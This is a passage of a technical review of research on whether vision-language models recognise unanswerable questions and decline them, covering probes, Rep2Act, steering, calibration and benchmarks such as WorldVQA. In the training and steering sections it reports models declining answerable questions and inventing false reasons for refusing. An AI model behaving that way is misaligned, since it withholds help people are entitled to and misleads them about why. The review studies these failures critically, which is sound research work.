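To find out whether a model registers the problem before it starts to answer, He and Chen recorded its hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these states over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the answerability direction d. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

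z = (h − c) · d / σ

where c is the midpoint between the two averages and σ measures how widely the training questions spread along the direction. Positive scores suggest an answerable question and negative scores an unanswerable one.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the answerable average is (3, 1) and the unanswerable average is (1, 1). The direction is (1, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). If σ is 1, a question with the state (1.5, 4) scores −0.5, which puts it on the unanswerable side. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

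He and Chen computed one direction for each prompt and tested whether the directions were interchangeable. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the judgment direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 when the model received the judgment prompt and 0.90 when it received only the question. In the 7B model, the figures were 0.95 and 0.94. The hidden states therefore contain much the same information whether or not the prompt mentions answerability.

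This is better evidence than Vo and colleagues' recognition probes, which may have detected artificial noise in the damaged pictures. The VAD-R photographs are unedited, and classifiers given only the question or only the picture failed, so a direction that works must depend on both together. The model may still not use this information when it answers. He and Chen suggest that ordinary training rewards answering so strongly that the signal has little influence on the reply, but they don't test this.

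### Training the model to decide first

Their training method, Rep2Act, makes the model start every reply with a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by an answer or a refusal.

The decision depends on a weighted average of two probabilities. One comes from a small classifier that reads the later layers' hidden states at the end of the prompt, and the other comes from the model's own scores for the tokens A and U. For the 3B model, He and Chen weight the two equally. If the classifier gives A a probability of 30% and the token scores give it 60%, the average is 45%, so the model declines. For the 7B model, the classifier's weight is only 15%, so the same two probabilities average 55.5% and the model answers.

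Two extra losses shape the training. The margin loss pushes the scores of the two tokens apart:

margin loss = max(0, 1 − (score of the right token − score of the wrong token))

If the question is unanswerable and the scores are 2.4 for U and 2.0 for A, the model chooses correctly, but the loss is still 0.6. The loss is zero once the correct token's score is at least 1 higher than the other's.

The route-contrastive loss is meant to stop a model from choosing U and then answering anyway. He and Chen take the reference reasoning and answer for each training question and measure how improbable the model finds them, first after the right token and then after the wrong one. They average the difference over the reasoning and the answer to get g:

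route-contrastive loss = max(0, 0.1 − g)

If the wrong token makes the reasoning harder to predict by 0.04 per token and the answer by 0.06, g and the loss are both 0.05. The loss falls to zero when the reference text is clearly more probable after the right token than after the wrong one.

The table shows what each loss contributed for the 3B model on the VAD-R test set. A decision is right if the model declines an unanswerable question or answers an answerable one, even incorrectly.

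| Training | Right decisions | Replies that match their token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| Margin loss | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| Route-contrastive loss | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

With the margin loss alone, the model was better at deciding whether to answer, but 11% of its replies contradicted its decision. Other training methods produce similar contradictions. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models to decline MoHoBench questions, and in the worst case 33.2% of replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

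He and Chen also tried moving the hidden states towards their positions under the judgment prompt. This raised the share of correct decisions by less than one percentage point over ordinary fine-tuning with the decision token. Switching prompts moves the hidden state mostly in directions other than the answerability direction. In the last layer of the 3B model, the shift had a length of 10 along the answerability direction and 91 across the remaining directions.

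### How much Rep2Act gains

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or decline on 56.7% of the test questions. Rep2Act raised this to 86.3%, and raised the 7B model from 59.3% to 88.7%. The trained 3B model declines 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declines 13.3% of the answerable ones, which it never did before. On three ordinary sets of visual questions, scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original model's.

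The hidden-state classifier contributes little at the moment of decision. Adding it to the token scores raised the share of questions the 3B model classified correctly from 86.3% to 87.3%, and made no difference for the 7B model. A much simpler baseline, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a logistic regression on the scores the model gives to possible first words of its reply, does almost as well on the 7B model. It classified 87.3% of the questions correctly, one point less than Rep2Act, or three questions out of 300. On the 3B model it was nearly seven points behind.

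He and Chen emphasise that with Rep2Act, the 3B model beats GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on TUBench in F1, a score that combines the share of unanswerable questions a model rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. Its average F1 is 53.3%, compared with 37.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, 52.2% for GPT-4o and 29.6% for the untrained 3B model. But a model that called every TUBench question unanswerable would average about 65%, because F1 favours rejection. Rep2Act raises the 3B model's accuracy from 59.2% to 64.9%, which is still below GPT-4o's 66.7%. The largest gain in F1, from 19.0% to 62.2%, is on tables with blanked cells, where the picture alone shows whether the question can be answered. F1 on photographs didn't improve.

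Those results use TUBench's own prompts. With He and Chen's prompt, Rep2Act correctly classified 54.2% of TUBench questions and 55.4% of UNK-VQA questions, little better than guessing. So what the model learned from VAD-R carries over poorly to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

### Whether the reason is right

A model can correctly refuse to answer but give a false reason. One VAD-R question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away in the photograph to read. The logistic-regression baseline correctly declined to answer, but its explanation was that the image contained no blue billboard. Rep2Act's explanation was that the billboard was too distant and out of focus. The baseline's reason would lead a user to look for the billboard elsewhere, when a closer photograph of it would show the number.

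The baseline often makes such mistakes because it inserts a fixed opening, "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", and leaves the untrained model to complete the sentence. With the 3B model, the baseline made the right decision in 81.3% of cases, but only 26.0% of its replies had the right content.

He and Chen had Qwen3.8-27B judge the content of each reply by comparing it with the photograph and a reference. An answer has to be correct, and a refusal has to name the missing evidence. The reference for a refusal is a written explanation, not one of the six labels, so the score doesn't show how often a model cites cropping when the real problem is resolution. The score also combines correct answers with correct reasons for refusing. A researcher could use VAD-R's labels for a more exact test by sorting each stated reason into the six categories and counting how many match the label.

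### Steering the model towards refusal

Unlike Rep2Act, which changes the model's weights, *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) changes only its hidden states, as it reads the prompt. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from many thousands. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and adding that direction to the hidden state strengthens the feature.

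To find useful features, they built 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. In 5,000 of them, the right answer was among the options. In the rest, they paired the question with the wrong picture, asked about an absent object, added a false premise or removed the right option. They ran LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on these questions and kept the ones it handled correctly. They then selected the three features most associated with declining and the three most associated with answering.

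For a new question, Hasanov and colleagues' method adds the three declining directions and subtracts the three answering ones. The strength depends on how active the declining features already are. Under their formula, a typical unanswerable question from their training set gets 88% of the full strength and a typical answerable one gets 12%.

The table gives results on UNK-VQA, with "Unanswerable" as one of four options. The harmonic mean is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

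| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Decline when P(True) is low | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No has the highest harmonic mean, but the margin is small. Its 95% interval, from 38.0 to 39.5, overlaps with the interval for P(True). Adding a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0 at its best setting. Steering with random features gave 35.6, so the choice of features matters. LLaVA is a weak model for this test. With steering, it gets only 31.5% of the answerable questions right, compared with 25% for random choice among four options.

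On MM-UPD, Dr. No's effect depended on why the question had no answer. A model passes an item only if it answers the original question and declines the altered version. When the picture didn't match the question, Dr. No raised the pass rate from 53.4% to 57.6%, ahead of every method based on uncertainty scores. When the right option was missing, Dr. No reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for the best uncertainty score, even though one of its four kinds of training question also lacked the right option.

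Hasanov and colleagues also tested text-only questions on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B. They found new features from unanswerable maths problems instead of reusing the ones found with pictures. Steering with these features raised the average harmonic mean on three other sets of maths questions from 71.1 to 77.6. On MuSiQue, where a model has to combine facts from several documents, a simple baseline did better than steering. They conclude that different sources of unanswerability need different signals.

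### One tendency to refuse or several

If features found with unreadable photographs also made a model decline questions about obscure facts, that would suggest a general tendency to refuse, which could be triggered by a blurred photograph of a moth or by a question about a species' range that the model doesn't know. An app could then use one control to make the model more cautious, but the strength of the features' activation wouldn't show whether the user needs a better photograph or a reference book.

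Studies of text-only models provide some evidence for a shared tendency to decline. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises, and found the single direction that best matched all three. Adding this direction to the hidden states of three models made them decline 88% to 93% of the trivia questions they had previously answered, although it was computed without any trivia questions.

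The models also invented reasons for not answering. One question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and the answer is Cleopatra. Under steering, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of such a person, and Gemma 3 called it a trick question, claiming that neither man had children.

The stated reason for refusing also depends on which direction is applied. Lim and colleagues applied all three to a question whose answer was in the accompanying text. The model replied that the text did not contain the information under the missing-evidence direction, and that the question was too vague under the maths direction. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, likewise found that directions for ambiguous questions and for missing knowledge each affected the other kind of refusal, which suggests that they overlap. Their missing-knowledge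 questions concern invented things, such as the author of a novel that doesn't exist, so they don't cover real facts that a model lacks.

For each vision-language model, Suresh and colleagues computed a direction from MoHoBench questions that the model had declined or answered without being instructed to do either. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. None of the models refused simple requests to describe a picture, so the direction doesn't make them refuse everything. But only 43% to 82% of the new refusals cited the evidence in the image as the reason, and most of the others gave no clear reason. An instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, also raised refusal rates, by 18 to 41 points.

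Models most likely have a shared tendency to decline, along with weaker signals that depend on the cause. None of these studies tests what matters most here, which is whether a direction found with unreadable pictures also responds when the picture is clear but the model lacks the fact. A test could compare a blurred photo of a pale tussock moth with a sharp photo of one whose range the model doesn't know. If both gave the same score, we couldn't use the direction to explain a refusal.

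### Checking the visual evidence for each answer

In *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Gu, Santana and Cruz (2026) propose looking for evidence in the picture instead of a signal in the hidden states. They have not yet tested the method on any model.

The method first divides the picture into crops. For each crop and for the whole picture, it compares the probability of a possible answer with its probability when there is no picture. The logarithm of the ratio shows how much that view supports the answer. The method averages this over the views and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between them:

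support = average − λ × standard deviation

A small moth could score low on this measure. Suppose the support for "pale tussock" is 2 in the one crop that contains the moth, 0.5 in the whole picture and 0 in three crops of background. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.77, so with λ = 1 the overall support is −0.27, even though one crop shows the moth clearly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend comparing the measure with one that uses only the best view. They also note that every crop may agree on a wrong answer if the model is relying on expectation.

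The second step shifts the answer probabilities towards the better-supported candidates, up to a fixed limit. The third step decides whether to answer at all. It uses labelled pictures to choose a risk threshold that lets the model answer as many questions as possible while keeping an upper bound on its error rate below a target:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(L / δ) / 2n)

L is the number of thresholds tried, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and n is the number of questions answered. With 20 thresholds, a δ of 5% and 500 answers, the second term is 0.077. If a model got 2% of those answers wrong, the upper bound on its error rate would be 9.7%, too high for a target of 5%. Meeting that target at the same observed error rate would take about 3,300 answers, each about a different picture. The guarantee would also apply only to pictures similar to those used to set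 the threshold, so if those were sharp photographs, it wouldn't cover dark ones.

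## Admitting that a fact is unknown when the image is clear

Most of the refusals in these tests concern pictures that don't show the answer. But a sharp photograph may show a moth that one model can't identify and another can, so researchers can't label a question about its species unanswerable for every model. They have to find out what each model knows, and then check whether it admits that it doesn't know the rest.

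### Naming what a clear picture shows

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name what a picture shows. It comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Its 3,500 questions ask only for an identification, such as the species of a bird or the owner of a logo, whereas VisualSimpleQA often asks for a further fact about the thing in the picture. WorldVQA also excludes questions that require arithmetic, several steps of reasoning or reading text in the picture.

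The researchers tried to keep poor pictures from causing the errors. They rejected pictures with labels or watermarks, and things that nobody could identify by appearance alone. Gemini 3 Pro checked that each picture was clear and ruled out other plausible answers. A person who had not seen the reference answer also tried each question, and the researchers reviewed every mismatch.

They also looked up how common each name is in a large collection of image captions. The questions that were harder for the models tended to involve rarer names, as we would expect if the models lacked the knowledge. However, rare species can also be harder to tell apart by sight. Even if a picture is clear to a person and to Gemini 3 Pro, another model's image encoder may not preserve the wing markings.

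The table shows results for six of the 16 models. It leaves out questions about people, which many commercial models refuse to answer for privacy reasons.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 29.3% |
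| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |

No model reached 50%, partly because Zhou and colleagues removed easy questions. They dropped every question that five leading models all answered correctly, and a random selection of the other easy ones. On 28% of the remaining questions, none of the five was right. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would recognise the things people usually photograph.

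GPT-5.1 answered 84% of the questions and got 71% of those wrong, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a cautious model that answers only when certain. The prompt may have reduced refusals, since it contained an instruction to give as much detail as possible and no mention of declining.

The grading rules also discourage accurate partial answers. If the question asks for the species, "moth" counts as wrong, just like the name of the wrong species. Zhou and colleagues report that models often answer questions about nature and culture with general words like "flower", and want to stop models from avoiding questions this way. That is reasonable in a test of knowledge, but a model that answered "a moth, but I can't name the species" could also be marked wrong, even though it accurately reported what it knows.

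More recent models score higher. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) published results for a version of the test called ForceAnswer.

| Model | WorldVQA ForceAnswer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 |

The name suggests that models had to answer every question, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A test that forces an answer also can't show whether a model would have admitted that it didn't know.

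### Confidence in the wrong name

Zhou and colleagues also asked five models for their best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.379 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.423 | 0.396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.440 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 0.648 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, without | 0.690 | 0.252 |

All five models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of its answers, although it gets only about half of the names right. Only GPT-5.1 often reported low confidence.

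The researchers intend the slope to show how closely accuracy follows confidence, with 1 as the ideal. But the published slopes are close to average accuracy divided by average confidence. If Kimi K2.5 was as accurate as in the main test and overconfident throughout, its average confidence would be 84.2% (46.3% plus 37.9 points), and 46.3 divided by 84.2 is 0.55. If that is what the slope measures, it largely repeats the ECE. Neither figure shows whether a model is less confident in its wrong names than in its right ones, which AUROC would measure.

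Small models often state at least 90% confidence about pictures too foggy to make out, and these much larger models do the same about clear pictures of things they can't name.

### Estimating what a model knows

To train a model to admit that it doesn't know a fact, researchers first need examples of facts it doesn't know. They usually sample several answers to the same question and count how many are right. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, sample ten answers and label a question "known" if at least seven are right. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing the Line*, set thresholds at 80% and 20%, and label the questions in between "mixed".

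Suppose a researcher shows a model a sharp photograph of a pale tussock and asks ten times where the insect is native. The right answer is Europe and Asia.

| Ten answers | One threshold (Song and colleagues) | Two thresholds (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine right, one "North America" | Known | Known |
| Seven right, three "Africa" | Known | Mixed |
| Four right, six naming various other regions | Unknown | Mixed |
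| Ten "North America" | Unknown | Unknown |

In the last row, the answers all agree, so semantic entropy would be zero and would not reveal the error. Comparing the answers with the truth does reveal it. But the researcher needs the right answer to make that comparison, so an app can't use this method on a new question. The method can only provide training examples, in the hope that the model learns to recognise similar cases by itself.

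Ten samples give a rough estimate. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly each time will get seven or more right in 38% of sets of ten, so the question will sometimes be labeled "known" by luck. When Wang and colleagues tried different pairs of thresholds, the pair with the widest gap worked best. They infer that the uncertain questions between the thresholds may not help with fine-tuning.

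The choice of threshold also determines how heavily a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. With a threshold of 70%, the model learns to refuse a question that it would answer correctly six times out of ten. That makes sense only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If a refusal scores zero, answering with a 70% chance of being right breaks even when a wrong answer loses about 2.3 times as much as a right answer gains.

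A more basic weakness is that the method can't identify why a model's answers are inconsistent. A model might get four answers right because it half remembers the range, because it can't make out the wings and sometimes guesses the right species, or because of a recall failure. All three cases get the same label, so training teaches the model to give the same refusal in each.

Song and colleagues try to exclude errors caused by poor vision by having a Qwen2.5-VL model select questions that have clear pictures and precise answers and require outside knowledge. They then test LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model that may not make out everything the Qwen model can. A better check would be to repeat the ten samples with the moth's name in the question, and to remove the example if the model then usually answered correctly.

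### Training refusals on unknown facts

Song and colleagues built the Visual-Idk dataset from InfoSeek, a collection of questions that need encyclopedic knowledge about things in pictures. It has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% known and 40% unknown to the model they were training.

Each training question has a preferred response and a rejected one. For a known question, the right answer is preferred to "I don't know". For an unknown question, "I don't know" is preferred to the wrong answer the model was most confident in. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred responses, with three preference optimisation methods (DPO, CPO and ORPO), which also use the rejected ones.

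ORPO, for instance, adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, based on the odds of each response. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the response, and r is the odds of the preferred response divided by the odds of the rejected one:

penalty = −log (r / (1 + r))

Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% and "North America" 20%. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so their ratio r is 6 and the penalty, using natural logarithms, is 0.15. If the two probabilities were equal, r would be 1 and the penalty would be 0.69.

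The main measure is the Truthful Rate, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly or rightly refuses because the answer is unknown. A model that refused every question would score 40%. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B performs when the prompt invites it to admit ignorance and includes one example answer and one example refusal.

| Training | Answered correctly | Unknown and refused | Truthful Rate |
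|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| DPO | 45.3% | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| CPO | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| ORPO | 40.0% | 26.5% | 66.5% |

CPO gave the best result, raising the rate from 57.9% to 67.3%. The prompt alone had raised the untrained model's rate by about as much, from 47.6% to 57.9%. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, ORPO did best, raising the rate from 69.4% to 76.6%.

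Ordinary fine-tuning gets a similar total, but the resulting model is much less useful. It refuses 92% of the unknown questions but correctly answers fewer than half of the known ones. The Truthful Rate does not show this tradeoff because it counts correct answers and justified refusals equally. Without the invitation to refuse, fine-tuning had the highest rate for the 7B model, at 67.1%, yet Song and colleagues describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score in that condition.

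### Discernment or general caution

A model that simply refused more often would lose correct answers along with wrong ones. CPO made the 7B model refuse 44% of the unknown questions that it had previously tried to answer, while its total of correct answers fell by only 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning made it refuse 88% of such questions, but its total of correct answers fell by 39%. CPO therefore seems to have taught the model to pick out many of the questions it would get wrong. The 6% drop may understate the unnecessary refusals, though, because the model could also have learned facts during training that let it answer other questions correctly.

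Song and colleagues offer another kind of evidence, which they call internal probing. They force the model to answer every question with "I don't know" and record the probability it assigns to those words, rather than using a classifier on hidden states. The table converts their results into the typical probability of each token, before and after training with ORPO.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
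|---|---|---|
| Known | 41% | 47% |
| Unknown | 45% | 53% |

They conclude that the model has learned to recognise its limits instead of memorising a phrase. But after training, the refusal became more probable for known questions as well as unknown ones. On their logarithmic scale, it rose by 0.17 for unknown questions and 0.12 for known ones, so most of the change was a general increase in readiness to refuse. The gap between the two kinds of question existed before training and grew only from 0.08 to 0.13. These averages don't show how often the model could tell an individual known question from an unknown one.

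The transfer results are also mixed. Song and colleagues tested the models on the unanswerable photographs in VizWiz and on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 95.6% on VizWiz, and CPO reached 93.9% on PMC-VQA. But both tests count only refusals, so a model that always refused would score 100%. The medical questions have answers, but the researchers treat refusal as the only truthful response because the untrained model usually lacks the expertise to answer them.

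Even before training, the model refused about 84% of the VizWiz questions. Wang and colleagues found that the same model refused only 9% of a similar set when the prompt didn't mention refusing, so the prompt probably accounts for most of these refusals.

ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is a fairer test because Song and colleagues used the same ten-sample method to select equal numbers of known and unknown questions.

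| Training | Answered correctly | Unknown and refused | Truthful Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 25.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0% | 35.5% | 59.5% |
| DPO | 33.9% | 26.2% | 60.1% |
| CPO | 26.8% | 35.8% | 62.6% |
| ORPO | 28.1% | 35.7% | 63.8% |

With ORPO, the model refused 41% of the unknown questions it had previously attempted, and its correct answers fell by 7%. Some ability to identify its likely errors therefore carried over to science. For the medical and blurred pictures, the results could reflect either this ability or general caution.

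Even if the model could really tell which questions it was likely to get wrong, its reply wouldn't show the user why it declined, because it learned to give the same reply to all of them.

### Training both boundaries together

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang and colleagues had already tried to train models to refuse in both situations. They define an extrinsic boundary between what the image shows and what it leaves out, and an intrinsic boundary between what the model can work out and what it can't. A question about a moth that is out of frame crosses the extrinsic boundary, while a question about the range of a moth in plain view crosses the intrinsic boundary if the model doesn't know the range.

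These boundaries don't quite match the division between perceptual and knowledge uncertainty, because the intrinsic boundary covers both what a model can perceive and what it knows. It includes cases where a person can see a moth but the model can't make it out. The researchers estimate this boundary from the accuracy of sampled answers, which can't separate failures of perception from gaps in knowledge.

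For the extrinsic boundary, they paired questions with the wrong pictures and had GPT-4o write questions that the pictures couldn't answer. They then trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on right answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones. The other added a preference method, CA-DPO, which also makes use of the mixed questions:

loss = −[c × f(right, wrong) + (1 − c) × f(refusal, wrong)]

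Here c is the share of sampled answers that were right, and f rises as training makes the first of its two responses more probable relative to the second. If the model got four of ten answers about the moth right, the preference for the right answer over the wrong one has a weight of 0.4, and the preference for refusing over the wrong answer has a weight of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues score a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Their trustworthiness score is the average multiplied by 100. Unlike the Truthful Rate, it doesn't require anyone to decide which test questions a model can answer correctly. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of questions that were not part of the training.

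| Questions and training | Correct | Refused | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA: none | 78.6% | 0.0% | 57.1 |
| A-OKVQA: fine-tuning | 55.5% | 36.2% | 47.2 |
| A-OKVQA: CA-DPO | 72.2% | 17.6% | 62.1 |
| GQA: none | 59.7% | 0.0% | 19.3 |
| GQA: fine-tuning | 50.5% | 23.9% | 24.8 |
| GQA: CA-DPO | 60.4% | 13.0% | 33.8 |
| MMMU: none | 34.7% | 0.0% | −30.6 |
| MMMU: fine-tuning | 15.2% | 69.7% | 0.1 |
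| MMMU: CA-DPO | 19.7% | 56.7% | −4.0 |

After CA-DPO, the model's refusals on A-OKVQA were well targeted. Assuming training left the remaining answers unchanged on both benchmarks, about 64% of the A-OKVQA refusals replaced wrong answers, although only 21% of the original answers were wrong. On MMMU, about 73% of the refusals replaced wrong answers, but 65% of the original answers were wrong, so refusing at random would have done nearly as well. Part of the reason is that MMMU is mostly multiple choice, and some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses. Even so, the model scored slightly below zero on MMMU after CA-DPO, while refusing every question would have scored zero.

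The training also made the 7B model refuse more often when evidence was missing. Its refusal rate on unanswerable VizWiz questions rose from 9.0% to 76.0% with fine-tuning and to 70.0% with CA-DPO. These sets contain no answerable questions, so, like the VizWiz test by Song and colleagues, they can't show whether the model also refuses questions it should answer.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model's hidden states distinguish a lack of visual information from a lack of knowledge. They took 2,000 questions that the model couldn't answer, some for each reason, and trained a small classifier on the hidden state of the first token of the reply. They report high accuracy on 200 further questions and conclude that the hidden states do distinguish the two.

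This is close to the test that studies of refusal directions lack, but the questions came from different sources. Those beyond the extrinsic boundary were invented by GPT-4o or were mismatched pairs, while the rest were ordinary questions from existing datasets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the questions. He and Chen found such clues in other benchmarks, and their check would help here.

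The model's replies don't reveal what its hidden states contain. The researchers took the training refusals from a fixed list, including "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this question is outside my area of expertise", without matching them to the reason for refusing. A model trained this way could learn to claim a lack of expertise when the actual problem is that the moth is out of frame. Wang and colleagues leave explanations to future work.

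### Knowing too little to notice the doubt

A model may need knowledge of a subject even to notice that a picture of it is ambiguous. Wang and Nalisnick (2026) found in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* that inviting a model to decline to answer works well for everyday photographs but fails for images of galaxies. The details below come from their preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025).

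Researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one task, the models sorted 1,000 photographs with varying amounts of added noise or blur into ten everyday categories, such as cat and automobile. When the prompt didn't offer the option to decline, accuracy fell sharply as the damage increased. When the prompt told the models to reply "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous, they declined to classify more of the badly damaged pictures and were right much more often about the rest.

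The invitation also worked for clear pictures that fitted none of the categories, which made up 1,200 of the 3,000 photographs. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97.4% of these, and 96.4% of its rejections were correct. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, rejected 71.8%, and 99.1% of its rejections were correct.

The results were less consistent on ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models had to label 1,000 real recordings as normal or abnormal and reject 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected about 889 of the real recordings. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection. But the prompt also allowed "unknown" when a signal couldn't be classified, so "unknown" may be an accurate reply from a model that can't read an ECG. Qwen2-7B did almost perfectly by their measure, which doesn't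 check whether the model was right to label a recording normal or abnormal.

The galaxy test used 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. Each image has a score for how much the volunteers agreed, so the researchers knew which galaxies were hard to classify. The models were less accurate when agreement was lower. Giving them the option to decline helped only slightly, and they kept answering about galaxies on which the volunteers had disagreed.

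To look for signs of uncertainty that the answers didn't show, Wang and Nalisnick measured caption diversity. They had the model describe each image 20 times, converted every description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared all 190 pairs:

caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between two captions

If three captions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, so the diversity is 0.2. If a model describes a noisy picture of a cat as a cat, a rug and a snowy field, the similarities are lower and the diversity is higher.

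On the damaged photographs, caption diversity rose with the level of damage, and captions were more diverse for the pictures a model declined to classify than for those it classified. On the galaxies, caption diversity stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. The volunteers were divided over whether one galaxy had spiral arms, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B described it in much the same way each time.

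Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lack the specialist knowledge to see what is ambiguous. Someone who knows that a galaxy's spiral arms matter will look for them and notice that they are faint, while someone who doesn't may see only a bright smudge. Similarly, someone who doesn't know which mark identifies a moth may not notice that the mark is hidden.

The caption results alone are weak evidence for this explanation. A general description needn't mention spiral arms, and faint arms change a picture much less than heavy noise does. However, the researchers also sampled repeated answers to the classification question, and the models' confidence was flat there too. A stronger test would be to teach a model about galaxies and see whether its captions and refusals begin to follow the volunteers' disagreement.

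Wang and Nalisnick propose using caption diversity to predict whether a model will decline to answer when it should. This is practical because developers can measure diversity without knowing the correct answers. They do need a set of pictures ranging from clear to ambiguous, because low diversity for a single picture can mean either that the model recognises it easily or that it has too little knowledge to detect the difficulty.

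## Training a model to state visual and reasoning confidence separately

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to state two confidence levels instead of one, the first for what they see and the second for the reasoning that follows. Unlike Rep2Act, which trains a model to decide whether to answer, VL-Calibration has the model always answer and then rate its confidence in each part of its reply.

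### Two scores in one reply

The model first describes the picture, then reasons from the description to an answer. It then writes a short analysis of how certain each part is and ends with a visual confidence and a reasoning confidence, each a whole number from 0 to 10. Xiao and colleagues divide both by 10 and take their harmonic mean as the overall confidence. If a blurred photograph of a moth gets a visual confidence of 3 and a reasoning confidence of 9, the overall confidence is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45.

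They trained Qwen3-VL models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters and InternVL3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight replies to each of 12,000 questions. A formula gave each reply a reward, and training made replies with rewards above the average for that question more likely.

### A target for visual confidence

The training questions come with right answers, which provide a target for the overall confidence. But nobody has labelled whether the model's description of each picture is right, so Xiao and colleagues compute a substitute from two measurements.

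For the first, they hide a random 80% of the picture and run the model over its own description again. At every token, they compare the model's probabilities with those it gave for the full picture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large change means that the description depends on the picture. The second measurement is the average token entropy of the description, which is low when the model is sure of its words. The visual certainty score rises with the first and falls with the second:

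visual certainty = log(divergence) − log(entropy)

Suppose a description of the moth has a divergence of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.3. Its score is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. A description that hardly depends on the picture, with a divergence of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.4, has a score of log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. Xiao and colleagues then standardise the scores within each training batch and map them to the range from 0 to 1. If the batch's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the two descriptions get targets of 0.67 and 0.20.

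The score was checked against Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of 1,500 descriptions that Qwen3-VL-4B wrote before training. It separated correct descriptions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the other measures tried, including agreement between repeated answers. Many wrong descriptions still get high targets.

### Three rewards

Each reply earns a reward for a right answer and loses some of it for each of two errors in confidence:

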